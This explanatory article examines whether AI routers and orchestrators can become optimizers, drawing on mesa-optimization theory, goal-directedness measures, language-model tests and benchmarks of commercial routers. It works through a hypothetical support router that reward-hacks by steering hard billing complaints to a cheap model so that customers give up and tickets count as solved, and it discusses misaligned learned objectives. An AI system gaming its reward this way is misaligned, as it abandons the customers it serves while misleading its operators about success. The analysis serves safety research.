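# Can the routing and orchestration layers of multi-agent AI systems become optimizers?

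## What orchestration layers do and how they are built

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language models and other programs that share the work on a task. The orchestration layer is the separate software that connects them. It picks a model for each step, sets the order of the steps, chooses what information each model receives, and keeps some of what comes back. The models that do the work it assigns are called worker models. Engineers at first wrote orchestration layers by hand, mostly as simple code to connect the programs. Companies now train parts of the layer on data about its performance, and researchers have built versions in which one part rewrites the settings of the rest. The layer might therefore come to pursue a goal that nobody gave it, a worry that AI safety researchers first raised about single models.

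A router chooses which model handles a request. An orchestrator decides how to split a job, which model gets each piece, how to combine the results and when to stop. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes routing as a mechanism within orchestration. Orchestration provides the structure of the collaboration, and routing picks which agent (a language model that works through a task in steps, usually with tools) acts next. In a decentralized system, each agent may decide for itself where to send its messages, in which case there is no single router for an engineer to inspect.

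### One support ticket

Imagine a company that sells accounting software and uses AI to answer its customers' questions. It has two worker models, a cheap one at 2 cents a reply and a strong one at 12 cents. Its orchestration layer has four controllers, which are the components that make choices. The router chooses which model replies. The scheduler chooses which waiting job runs next. The memory manager chooses what the service stores, retrieves and deletes between tickets. The tuner changes the settings of the other three at 2 a.m. every night.

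A customer writes that exporting to PDF has crashed the program since the last update. The memory manager finds two notes on this customer: she runs version 8.2, and she reported a printing fault in March. It attaches only the first. From the message and the note, the router estimates the ticket's difficulty at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is below its threshold of 0.5, so it sends the ticket to the cheap model, which replies with a request for a log file. When the file arrives, the router raises its estimate to 0.7 and sends the ticket to the strong model, which has eleven jobs waiting. The scheduler moves the ticket to the front because the customer has already waited forty minutes. The strong model finds a missing font in the log and explains how to reinstall it. The memory manager then stores a one-line note about the font and deletes the log.

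After 24 hours without a reply from the customer, the service records the ticket as solved, and the tuner includes that record in its next run. The tuner uses past tickets to estimate how several hundred combinations of settings (the router's threshold, the queue priorities, the number of notes to keep) would have scored, with a point for each solved ticket and a deduction for cost. It then installs the combination with the highest estimated score. By morning the threshold is 0.72, and the cheap model would now handle a ticket like this one from start to finish.

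No component observed whether the export works. The service takes a customer's silence as evidence of success, but the customer may have given up.

Schedulers can do more than reorder a queue. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) describes one that groups requests by congestion and another that keeps a conversation's stored computation while the model waits for a tool to finish. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) distinguishes memory systems by which component selects what to read. A central orchestrator may select the memory sources, each agent may decide how much to read from a shared store, or the store's retrieval procedure may do most of the routing. The support service's memory manager is of the first kind.

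### Rules, prompts and training

The oldest way to build a controller is to write down its rules. *ORCH* (2026), a paper on a deterministic orchestrator, gives typical examples, such as a table that sends every mathematics question to agent A, or a threshold above which a stronger agent gets the job. Commercial gateways, the services through which a company's programs reach many different models, still offer rules of this sort. TrueFoundry's gateway, for example, classifies a request as complex whenever the user's text contains two or more distinct reasoning phrases. A user who learned the phrases could presumably get the stronger model at will. But fixed rules have the advantage of consistency. According to Dholakia (2026), in *Auto Router v2*, users of LiteLLM, a gateway with its own routing software, wanted a fixed mapping from type of request to model so that they could find out afterwards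 why a response cost four times the usual amount. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* likewise advises developers to check that a task needs an agent, since a deterministic program may be enough.

A developer can also have a language model make the choice by describing the job in a prompt. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* shows two patterns. A triage agent can pass the conversation to a billing agent or a refund agent, which then becomes responsible for the reply, or a manager can keep the conversation and call specialists as tools. The triage agent can hand over only to agents listed in the developer's code. The developer doesn't have to train it on whether refunds were handled correctly, but it still has whatever habits the model's maker trained into it for other purposes. Swapping the underlying model may therefore change the routing even if the prompt stays the same.

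The remaining method is to train the controller on outcomes, which means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that its outputs score better by some measure. In August 2025, OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT that sent each message either to a quick model or to a slower one that reasons at length (*Introducing GPT-5*). OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users switching models, their preference rates for responses, and measured correctness. (That December, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and Go subscribers, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.) A router trained this way has no rule table that an engineer could read. Its behavior depends on which signals its makers chose and on what users did.

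One product can combine all of these. The LiteLLM router that Dholakia describes applies keyword rules first. A fixed scorer or a prompted language model then assigns the request to a tier of difficulty, with the fixed scorer as the fallback if the language model takes too long. Customers can also turn on Thompson sampling, a learning method, to choose among the models within a tier. The software estimates how often each model's answers get good feedback and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. For each request, it randomly draws a plausible success rate for each model and picks the model with the highest draw. It usually picks models with good records, but it sometimes picks little-tried models and so continues to learn about them.

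### Reward, episode and reward hacking

Much of the research on trained orchestration uses reinforcement learning, in which a learner receives a score, called a reward, for what it did but no example answer to copy. A policy is the rule a controller uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In a trained controller, the parameters encode this rule. An episode is the stretch of activity over which the learner's rewards are added up. If an episode has T steps with rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_T, training adjusts the parameters to raise the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

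Suppose the support company trains its router with a reward of 1 for each solved ticket, minus the cost in dollars, and each ticket takes one reply. On easy tickets the cheap model succeeds 90 percent of the time and the strong model 93 percent. The expected rewards are 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 for the cheap model and 0.93 − 0.12 = 0.81 for the strong one. On hard tickets the success rates are 40 and 80 percent, so the expected rewards are 0.38 and 0.68. Training will push the router toward the cheap model for easy tickets and the strong model for hard ones, although nobody wrote that rule. The rule also depends on the prices. If the strong model cost 48 cents a reply, it would earn only 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32 on hard tickets, and training would push the router toward the cheap model for those too. The same would happen at the original prices if the company weighted cost five times as heavily in the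 reward.

The choice of episode determines which outcomes count in the router's training. If the episode is a single reply, the router loses no reward when a bad answer brings the customer back an hour later. If it is the whole ticket, the second reply counts too. If it is the customer's year, a cancelled subscription could also count, but that signal arrives late and has many possible causes. Training doesn't directly push the router to cause or avoid outcomes outside the episode, because they add nothing to the total reward.

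Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure. Suppose the cheap model answers complaints about double billing with a polite request for five documents. Many customers give up, 24 hours pass, and each of these tickets scores 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. The strong model refunds customers, who then write back with another question and keep the ticket open. Training will shift billing complaints to the cheap model. This requires only a pattern in the data that links billing words and the cheap model to high scores, so the router doesn't need a plan or any representation of a customer who gives up. A router with fixed rules cannot drift in this way by itself, but the tuner also scores settings by whether customers stop replying, and could move the router's threshold to much the same effect.

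### Routing in late 2026

Automatic routing is now an ordinary commercial product. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, from November 2026, describes a service that chooses among more than 40 models for each request. It first discards models that cannot serve the request, such as those that do not accept images. It then ranks the rest for that prompt and picks one based on whether the customer has asked for quality, low cost or a balance. The router is a small machine-learning model, not a language model, and Microsoft trained it on hundreds of thousands of examples to predict which model will do best on a prompt. Part of the demand for routing comes from agents, since a single agent task can call a model dozens of times and many of those calls are routine.

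OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, has a router that uses more of the conversation's history. A fast model rates eleven aspects of each request, including the kind of task, its difficulty and whether the task has just changed. A routing policy weighs these ratings against live prices, benchmark results and the cost of moving the conversation to a new model. Signals from earlier turns carry over, so a repeated error or a failing test can trigger a switch. Customers can also set a list of allowed models, which the router cannot override.

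Cloudflare put a router into public beta in the autumn. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that judges the complexity of a request so that the gateway can weigh expected quality against price. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that the classifier also scores ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, and that practitioners have asked how the router keeps track of the stakes over a long agent session. The concern is reasonable, because the last message in such a session may be only "yes, go ahead," even when it approves deleting a database.

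Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reported in August that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter, which had 8 million users in May, for more than $8 billion. Salesforce and Databricks are building routing into their own platforms, according to Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026).

Each of these products makes a fairly narrow choice, but research systems give learned controllers more to decide. *Holos* (2026) describes a shift from hand-engineered teams of agents, with roles and order of work fixed in advance, toward treating orchestration as a decision problem for a learned or adaptive controller. *MemPilot* (2026) describes a similar shift in routing, from one choice per query to reinforcement learning over several steps. *Learning What to Retain* (2026) uses a single task-level reward to train how a system chooses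 roles and models, writes and retrieves memory, and decides when to stop. In such a design, one trained policy would do the work of the support service's router and memory manager, and some of its scheduler's work.

### Four forms of the question

Suppose that over two months the share of billing complaints going to the cheap model climbs from 40 to 95 percent, while customers with difficult billing problems cancel at a rising rate. An engineer who sees the graphs says the system is trying to get rid of difficult customers. This could be true in several different senses, or it could simply be false.

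The layer's tuner is an optimizer by design, because somebody programmed it to search for high-scoring settings. If its score counts silence as success, the drift is the ordinary result of optimizing a bad score, and the company can fix the drift by writing a better score.

Another possibility is that a trained component has learned to search internally. The company's router learned its decision procedure in training, so nobody wrote it. The router may have learned a simple association between billing words and the cheap model. It may instead have learned to compare options against its own criterion, which could differ from the reward. In that case, replacing the score with a better one might not correct the criterion.

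The layer may also be merely unstable. When the cheap model fails, customers write again, which lengthens the queue for the strong model. The router responds to the longer queue by sending more messages to the cheap model, and the cycle repeats until some customers leave. The graphs would look purposeful even though no component would be searching for that result.

Finally, the whole system might pursue a goal that none of its parts has. The router saves money, the scheduler favors quick tickets, the memory manager drops old complaints, and the tuner keeps whatever lowered costs last week. None of them represents the aim of having fewer difficult customers, so inspecting any one component would turn up nothing wrong. But that aim might still predict their joint behavior well, and their behavior might keep serving it when someone intervenes. If an engineer forced the router to send billing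 complaints to the strong model, the complaints might wait longer in the queue or reach the model without their notes, and the same customers would leave.

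## What makes something an optimizer

The engineer who thinks the support service is trying to get rid of difficult customers could test this in three ways. She could look inside the router for a calculation that compares options. She could disturb the service and see whether the same customers still leave. Or she could change what happens when a customer gives up, retrain the router, and see whether its choices change. Each test corresponds to a different definition of an optimizer or an agent, and these definitions classify some ordinary software differently.

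### Search against a stored objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the strictest definition. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system." An objective function assigns a number to each possibility. A route planner qualifies because it generates routes, computes a travel time for each and keeps the fastest. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, also qualifies because it adjusts the network's parameters step by step to lower a measure of error.

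A system must run a search to count as an optimizer, however good its results are. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle about as well as anything could, but it runs no search. Its designer did the searching, by comparing possible tools for the job. Hubinger and colleagues say the same is generally true of image classifiers, because training searches for parameters that give few errors and the finished network just computes a label. A router trained on solved tickets may also be the product of a search without running one itself.

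A trained network could, however, run a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select among possible networks the base objective. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses in its own search the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training.

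Their example is a maze in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, so a network that searched for routes to red things would score perfectly. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the same network might navigate skillfully to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal that appears to explain a system's behavior its behavioral objective. They define it formally as the result of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for working out a reward function from behavior. While all the doors are red, "reach doors" and "reach red things" explain the network's behavior equally well.

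The support company wants solved problems but rewards silence, so the base objective differs from what the programmers intend. Closing that gap is the outer alignment problem. The router might also have learned to search for whichever model writes the shortest replies, because short replies happened to go with closed tickets. Its mesa-objective would then differ from the base objective, and closing that gap is the inner alignment problem.

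The term "mesa-optimizer" is easy to confuse with "meta-optimizer," which means a system whose assigned task is optimization, such as the support service's nightly tuner or a program that tunes the settings of gradient descent. A mesa-optimizer may have any task, including routing, and it searches only because searching helped it do that task. The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta," since the learned search sits one level below the training process.

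A mesa-optimizer is the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, though people tend to picture a small agent hiding inside the network. The term also doesn't refer to the subagents of multi-agent software, which are workers that an orchestrator launches for part of a job. Both subagents and orchestrators may or may not be mesa-optimizers.

The definition is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition and that people can see little of what happens inside neural networks, so it would be hard to establish whether a given model is an optimizer. They set no minimum number of options, so a program that compares two numbers and takes the larger seems to qualify. They are ultimately worried about a system that consistently pushes the world in some unsafe direction. They assume internal search is enough to produce this, but add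 in a footnote that it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### Return to a target after a disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, drops the requirement of search. Flint defines an optimizing system as a whole physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way.

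One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of 2. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly moves it downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. If someone overwrites x halfway through, the program can still arrive at 1.41421…, though perhaps later. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that. The basin is smaller than Flint's description of it, which includes every number the computer can represent. With the essay's step size, a guess of −1 leads to −1.41421…, and a guess of 100 makes the estimates grow without limit.

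The bottle cap fails this definition as well. The water is inside the bottle from the start, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. A satellite also fails, because a push leaves it in a different orbit. A tree passes, because it still grows toward its full size after losing a branch. This conflicts with the view of Hubinger and colleagues, who describe plants as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected, without trying to achieve anything.

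A tree has no separate part that optimizes the rest. Flint argues that the question of which part of such a system is "the optimizer" may have no answer, just as nobody can say whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The same could be true of an orchestration layer whose router, scheduler and tuner all contribute to one result. Flint also distinguishes systems by how easily a tiny change gives them a new target. Altering a few memory cells can send a robot to a different destination, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. The support service is closer to the robot, since editing one number in the tuner's score could redirect it, which makes a wrong target easy to fix but also easy to introduce.

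The definition is broad enough that an epidemic that spreads from almost any first case seems to qualify. But it is hard to apply to a program that finds a minimum by algebra in a single step, even though finding minima is all the program does, because there is no intermediate estimate to disturb.

### Choices that depend on their effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents instead of optimizers. Agents are systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world" differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

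Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, the probability is 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns about the change and starts heading left passes the test. A clockwork mouse that always heads right fails, even though it was just as likely to get the cheese before the change.

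The method can also separate ends from means. Suppose an investigator arranges things so that the mouse's position has no effect on whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. But the answer depends on what the investigator chooses to measure. If the model leaves out the cheese, position itself will look like the goal.

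A thermostat fails the test because, if the heater were replaced with a device that cools the room, it would still switch the device on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the new device, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the policy generally doesn't once its parameters are frozen. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

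The support company's engineer could test this by retraining the router in a simulation where neglected customers keep writing angry messages instead of going quiet. If the new router stopped sending billing complaints to the cheap model, the old one had been sending them there partly because customers gave up. If the new router still sent them there, price would be the likelier explanation.

### How much a goal explains

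Finding a goal that fits the logs can't replace such experiments, because some goal always fits. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a brick has a behavioral objective, which is to do exactly what the brick does. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) makes the same point with a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them) that gives every outcome the same value. Every action is then equally good, so anything counts as a rational agent. That description is never wrong, but it doesn't help predict what the agent will do. The paper therefore calls an agent non-trivial only if it also behaves differently in at least two settings of its environment.

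MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn usefulness for prediction into a number. An investigator first picks a candidate goal. For each level of success that an agent with this goal might have, she works out the most random behavior that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. She then takes the version that best predicts what the system did and compares it with random guessing. For a single choice among n options, the score is

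G = max over β of E[ln p_β(chosen option)] − ln(1/n)

where E is the average over the system's choices, and p_β gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). The number β stands for competence. At zero the model guesses at random, and as β grows the model picks the best option more and more reliably.

If a mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8, and the model's average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing between two directions gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

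The same arithmetic applies to the support company's billing complaints. Suppose the candidate goal is for the customer to stop writing, and the cheap model always makes this more likely. When the router sent 40 percent of these complaints to the cheap model, the score was 0.02. The measure ignores direction, so this reflects a slight tendency away from the cheap model. At 95 percent, the score is 0.49. The goal of saving money also scores 0.49, because the cheap model both costs less and makes customers more likely to stop writing, so the high score can't distinguish the two goals. To tell them apart, the engineer would need cases in which the model more likely to make customers stop writing is also the more expensive one.

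The measure is zero for any goal that the system's choices can't affect. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell toward zero as they made the behavior more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, since hitting an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming. But every policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of taking its own actions, so a router's choices reveal little unless the investigator also measures their effects. Logs alone aren't enough, because the calculation requires running other policies in the same environment.

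A system can also score high on goal-directedness only because the conditions are familiar. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish a system's true goals from goals that merely correlate with them. Calling a system goal-directed should therefore mean that a goal predicts its choices and that those choices change to serve the goal when circumstances change.

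### Tests on language models

A system may also miss its goal because it can't do better, or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

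GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

The tasks involved stacking three to five virtual blocks. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it could measure each block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 percent. The researchers first tested how well the model measured a block when that was its only job, then estimated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully during the full task. For example, if random stacking gave 15 centimeters, the estimate was 17 and the model's actual towers reached 16.5, GD would be 0.75.

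A study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks. Encouragement in the prompt helped somewhat but did not make the models fully goal-directed.

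These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The tests also measured only how strongly the models pursued the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A model with a low score could therefore still be strongly pursuing some other goal, which is the possibility that matters most for an orchestrator.

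In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, navigate grid mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went toward the key. Someone who saw only those moves might conclude that its goal was to collect keys. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the model's own position and the goal, and plans several moves long. These findings are closer to the evidence that the strict definition of an optimizer requires, but they still fall short because a network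 can hold a plan without having compared it with others.

### Five hard cases

Five kinds of software show how the definitions differ. Kenton and colleagues discuss thermostats directly, and Hubinger and colleagues describe chess programs with built-in search as optimizers. Most of the other classifications are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

| System | Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues) | Return to a target (Flint) | Policy depends on effects (Kenton and colleagues) |
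|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, with the heater and the room | No alone; yes with its design process |
| Least-busy load balancer | Yes, trivially | Yes, with the servers | No alone; yes with its design process |
| Router that picks the highest score | Yes, but engineers wrote the search | No | No while frozen; yes with retraining |
| Frozen chess engine | Yes | Yes, against weaker opponents | No, unless it can take in new rules |
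| Trained orchestrator | Unknown without looking inside | Yes, if it recovers from failures | Depends on whether it can learn of the change |

A load balancer spreads requests over several servers, and a least-busy balancer sends each request to the server with the shortest queue. With twelve servers, it searches twelve options using a stored criterion, which technically meets the strict definition. If someone piles 200 requests onto one server, the queues gradually even out, so the balancer and servers together also meet Flint's definition. But a broken server that instantly rejects every request always has an empty queue, so the balancer will send it nearly every request. The balancer fails the test of Kenton and colleagues because its rule stays the same even though the effect of choosing that server has changed.

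In the highest-score router, a trained component predicts how well each model would handle the request, and ordinary code picks the model with the highest score. This router is an optimizer by design, but it isn't a mesa-optimizer, because engineers wrote the search and the trained component may be no more of an optimizer than the bottle cap. Flint excludes a network that identifies faces in a single pass, and a single routing decision is similar because it has no ongoing process to disturb. If one of the models deteriorates, the frozen router will keep choosing it until someone retrains the router.

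The definitions disagree most about the chess engine. It searches a huge number of continuations, and from many positions it will checkmate a weaker opponent whatever moves they make. But if the rules changed so that being checkmated won the game, a frozen engine would play as before and lose. It would therefore not be an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, even though few programs are more purposeful within a game. If an operator could load the new rules into the engine, the same search would produce different moves, and the engine would count as an agent.

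A trained orchestrator may well be in this position too. Its parameters are usually frozen, but if it's a language model, it may change its plan when told that the cheap worker has started inventing account numbers. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people adapt when told that their actions have new consequences. Flint's definition suggests a different check: shutting down a worker halfway through a job to see whether the orchestrator still gets it done. Neither check would settle whether the orchestrator searches internally.

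### The properties that matter for safety

The load balancer gets a yes in two columns, but people don't consider load balancers dangerous. A better guide to danger is how many options a system has, how far ahead it looks, and whether anyone chose its objective.

A load balancer with twelve servers has twelve choices for each request. An orchestrator that assigns ten steps of a job to any of five workers has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible assignments. If it also writes the workers' instructions, the number of options has no practical limit. Some of those options may score well in ways no engineer considered. Hubinger and colleagues worry in particular about optimizers that take extreme actions outside their intended scope, and about objectives and search procedures that carry over to the real world.

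How far ahead a system looks affects which actions are worth taking. A router that considers only the next reply has no reason to choose an action whose only benefit comes next week. A controller that predicts the course of a long job might keep spare workers running or keep a password, because either could be useful later. Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for AI systems that pursue longer-term goals by unsafe means, such as deceiving people or acquiring resources.

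An objective that nobody chose may be harmless on its own. A router that favored short replies would annoy some customers, and the company would eventually notice. The chess engine has great foresight, but its designers chose checkmate as its objective, and it can only make chess moves. The serious case is a system with all three properties: an unchosen objective, foresight, and many options. Developers deliberately give orchestrators many options and long jobs to make them useful, and an engineer can see both in the code. An unchosen objective isn't visible there, and it may match the intended objective in every case the system has handled so far, like the preference for red things in a maze full of red doors.

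## What trained routers optimize

Many trained routers are of the highest-score kind, in which ordinary code acts on learned predictions. For request j and model i, the trained component estimates the probability q̂ᵢⱼ of a correct answer and the cost ĉᵢⱼ of producing it. The code then picks the model with the highest value of

q̂ᵢⱼ − λ × ĉᵢⱼ

The number λ is how much accuracy the company will give up to save a dollar. The support company's reward, 1 for each solved ticket minus the cost in dollars, amounts to λ = 1. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rule gives the highest expected accuracy for a given average budget if the predictions are right.

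Training only adjusts the predictor until its estimates match recorded outcomes. An engineer can read the selection rule and change λ in seconds. The meaning of q̂ is harder to check because it depends on what the company records as a correct answer. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian et al., 2026) describes a commercial router whose operator can take the quality score from an automatic check, another model acting as judge, or user feedback. The router's reward is this score minus weighted penalties for cost, delay and failures such as malformed output. If the support company trained such a router on its own records, q̂ would estimate the probability that the customer stops writing.

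### Learning from live traffic

A company can train a router once and then freeze it. To train it, the company often runs every model on every training request and records how each one does. Live traffic provides less information, because the router gets a result only for the model it picked. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes it as a series of rounds in which the learner observes a context, takes an action and receives feedback for that action alone.

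OrcaRouter can run frozen or keep learning. While learning, it adds a bonus to each model's predicted reward that grows with the uncertainty of the prediction. Suppose it predicts 0.80 for a familiar model with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.75 for a new model with an uncertainty of 0.10. With the bonus, the scores are 0.82 and 0.85, so it tries the new model. A poor result lowers both the new model's predicted reward and its uncertainty, and the router goes back to the familiar model.

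Learning from bandit feedback is slow. Bao and colleagues trained four versions of their router from scratch this way and tested them on RouterArena, a public benchmark that combines accuracy and cost in one score. The four versions scored between 69.8 and 70.7. Sending every request to DeepSeek-chat, a cheap model, scored 70.3. The version the company submitted had started from complete records and scored 72.1, which put it second on the public ranking in May 2026.

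Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, built a router that also adjusts the price penalty as it goes. After each request, the software computes

new λ = old λ + 0.05 × (recent average cost ÷ budget − 1)

and keeps the result between 0 and 5. If recent spending is 20 percent over budget, λ rises by 0.01 with each request, and expensive models gradually lose out. The router also discounts old evidence, so that a result from 333 requests ago has about 37 percent of the weight of a new one.

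In simulations with three models, Taberner-Miller cut the price of the most expensive one to almost nothing. The router sent it more requests, then returned to cheaper models when the original price was restored. In another test, a mid-priced model's answers became about 18 percent worse with no change in price. On a moderate budget, that model's share of requests fell from 71 to 50 percent. Average spending never exceeded the ceiling by more than about 4 percent. But these simulations replayed recorded answers scored by an AI judge. Live feedback would arrive late and be noisier.

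A router like this passes Kenton and colleagues' test without retraining, because it changes its choices when their effects change. In that respect, it is closer to an agent than a frozen router is. But it still adapts toward the reward and budget that its designer specified.

### Why the hardest requests get the cheap model

One might expect a router to save its strongest model for the hardest requests. The standard rule does something else, which Wang and colleagues explain with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each request a difficulty d, and it sets the probability of a correct answer at

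σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model has an even chance on a request whose difficulty equals its ability. Sending a request to the strong model instead of the cheap one, which engineers call escalation, raises the probability of success by σ(θ_strong − d) − σ(θ_cheap − d). If the abilities are 2 and 0, the gains are:

| Difficulty | Cheap model succeeds | Strong model succeeds | Gain from escalation |
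|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The gain is greatest at difficulty 1, halfway between the two abilities. It shrinks on easy requests because both models succeed, and on very hard ones because both fail. If λ is 2 and the strong model costs 10 cents more, as in the support service, escalation has to add more than 0.20 to the probability of success. The rule therefore escalates requests of difficulty 1 and 3 but sends those of difficulty −2 and 4 to the cheap model. At difficulty 4, the strong model is more than six times as likely to succeed, but the rule uses only the difference between the probabilities, which is the same as at difficulty −2.

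Test data show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues sorted questions by difficulty and escalated one fifth of them at a time. Accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher when they escalated the second-hardest fifth than when they escalated the hardest.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the company wants. If no model can solve a request, paying for the strong model doesn't raise the accuracy score. Wang and colleagues think users would still want the more capable model to try, but they call this a design choice and treat their correction for it as optional. The support company might also want the strong model to try, since its hardest tickets could come from customers who have lost their accounts. In that case, the router could fail the customers the company cares about most even if λ and q̂ were both exactly right.

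### Commercial routers against random choice

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. They sent each router 800 questions, 100 in each of eight categories such as coding, mathematics and office work, and recorded which model it chose. They then ran the chosen models themselves so that they could grade and price every answer the same way.

Their baseline chooses between two models at random, regardless of the question. It picks Claude Opus 5, the most accurate of the 26 models in their main set, with a fixed probability, and otherwise picks Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was 1.6 points less accurate and 96 percent cheaper. Changing the probability changes the average cost, so they could match the baseline's cost to each router's. One OpenRouter setting answered 76.1 percent of questions correctly at about $43 per thousand questions. At the same cost, the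 baseline would have answered about 81.6 percent correctly.

| Router | Settings | Accuracy compared with random choice, in points | Link between difficulty and model ability (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | −1.0 | +0.15 |
| Nadir | 2 | −1.4 to −1.8 | +0.12 |
| OpenRouter | 6 | −2.0 to −8.8 | −0.16 to +0.08 |
| Microsoft Azure | 2 | −2.2 to −8.4 | +0.10 to +0.18 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | −4.1 to −8.8 | −0.12 to +0.07 |
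| OrcaRouter | 1 | −10.5 | +0.05 |

No router beat random choice, and only the vLLM router's shortfall was within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues had also given that router an advantage by fitting it on their own training questions, which came from the same categories as the test questions.

The last column gives gamma, which is calculated from every pair of questions that differ in both difficulty (the share of models that failed the question) and the ability of the model that the router chose. Gamma is the share of these pairs in which the harder question went to the stronger model, minus the share in which it went to the weaker one. A router that always sent the harder question to the stronger model would score 1. None of these routers scored above 0.20, which corresponds to getting 60 percent of the pairs in the right order.

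The comparison is a little unfair to some routers, because Gemini 3.7 Flash came out less than two weeks before the test and several did not yet offer it. When Wang and colleagues replaced the baseline's two models with older ones where necessary, five of the 14 settings came within the margin of error of the baseline, and the other nine still fell short. The questions were also single English requests from public benchmarks, which may not resemble what customers ask.

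Wang and colleagues work for Fastino Labs, an AI company, and propose their own router, but it also did no better than random choice, so the results do not favor it. They attribute these results to the models the routers could choose from. Even a router with perfect knowledge of each question's difficulty gained at most one point from having more than two well-chosen models. Many of the commercial routers had dozens or hundreds, most of which were worse value than some other model or mixture. OrcaRouter, which chose among ten models when it came second on RouterArena, spread the 800 questions in this test over 96. Its poor result may therefore be due more to its list of models than to its learning method.

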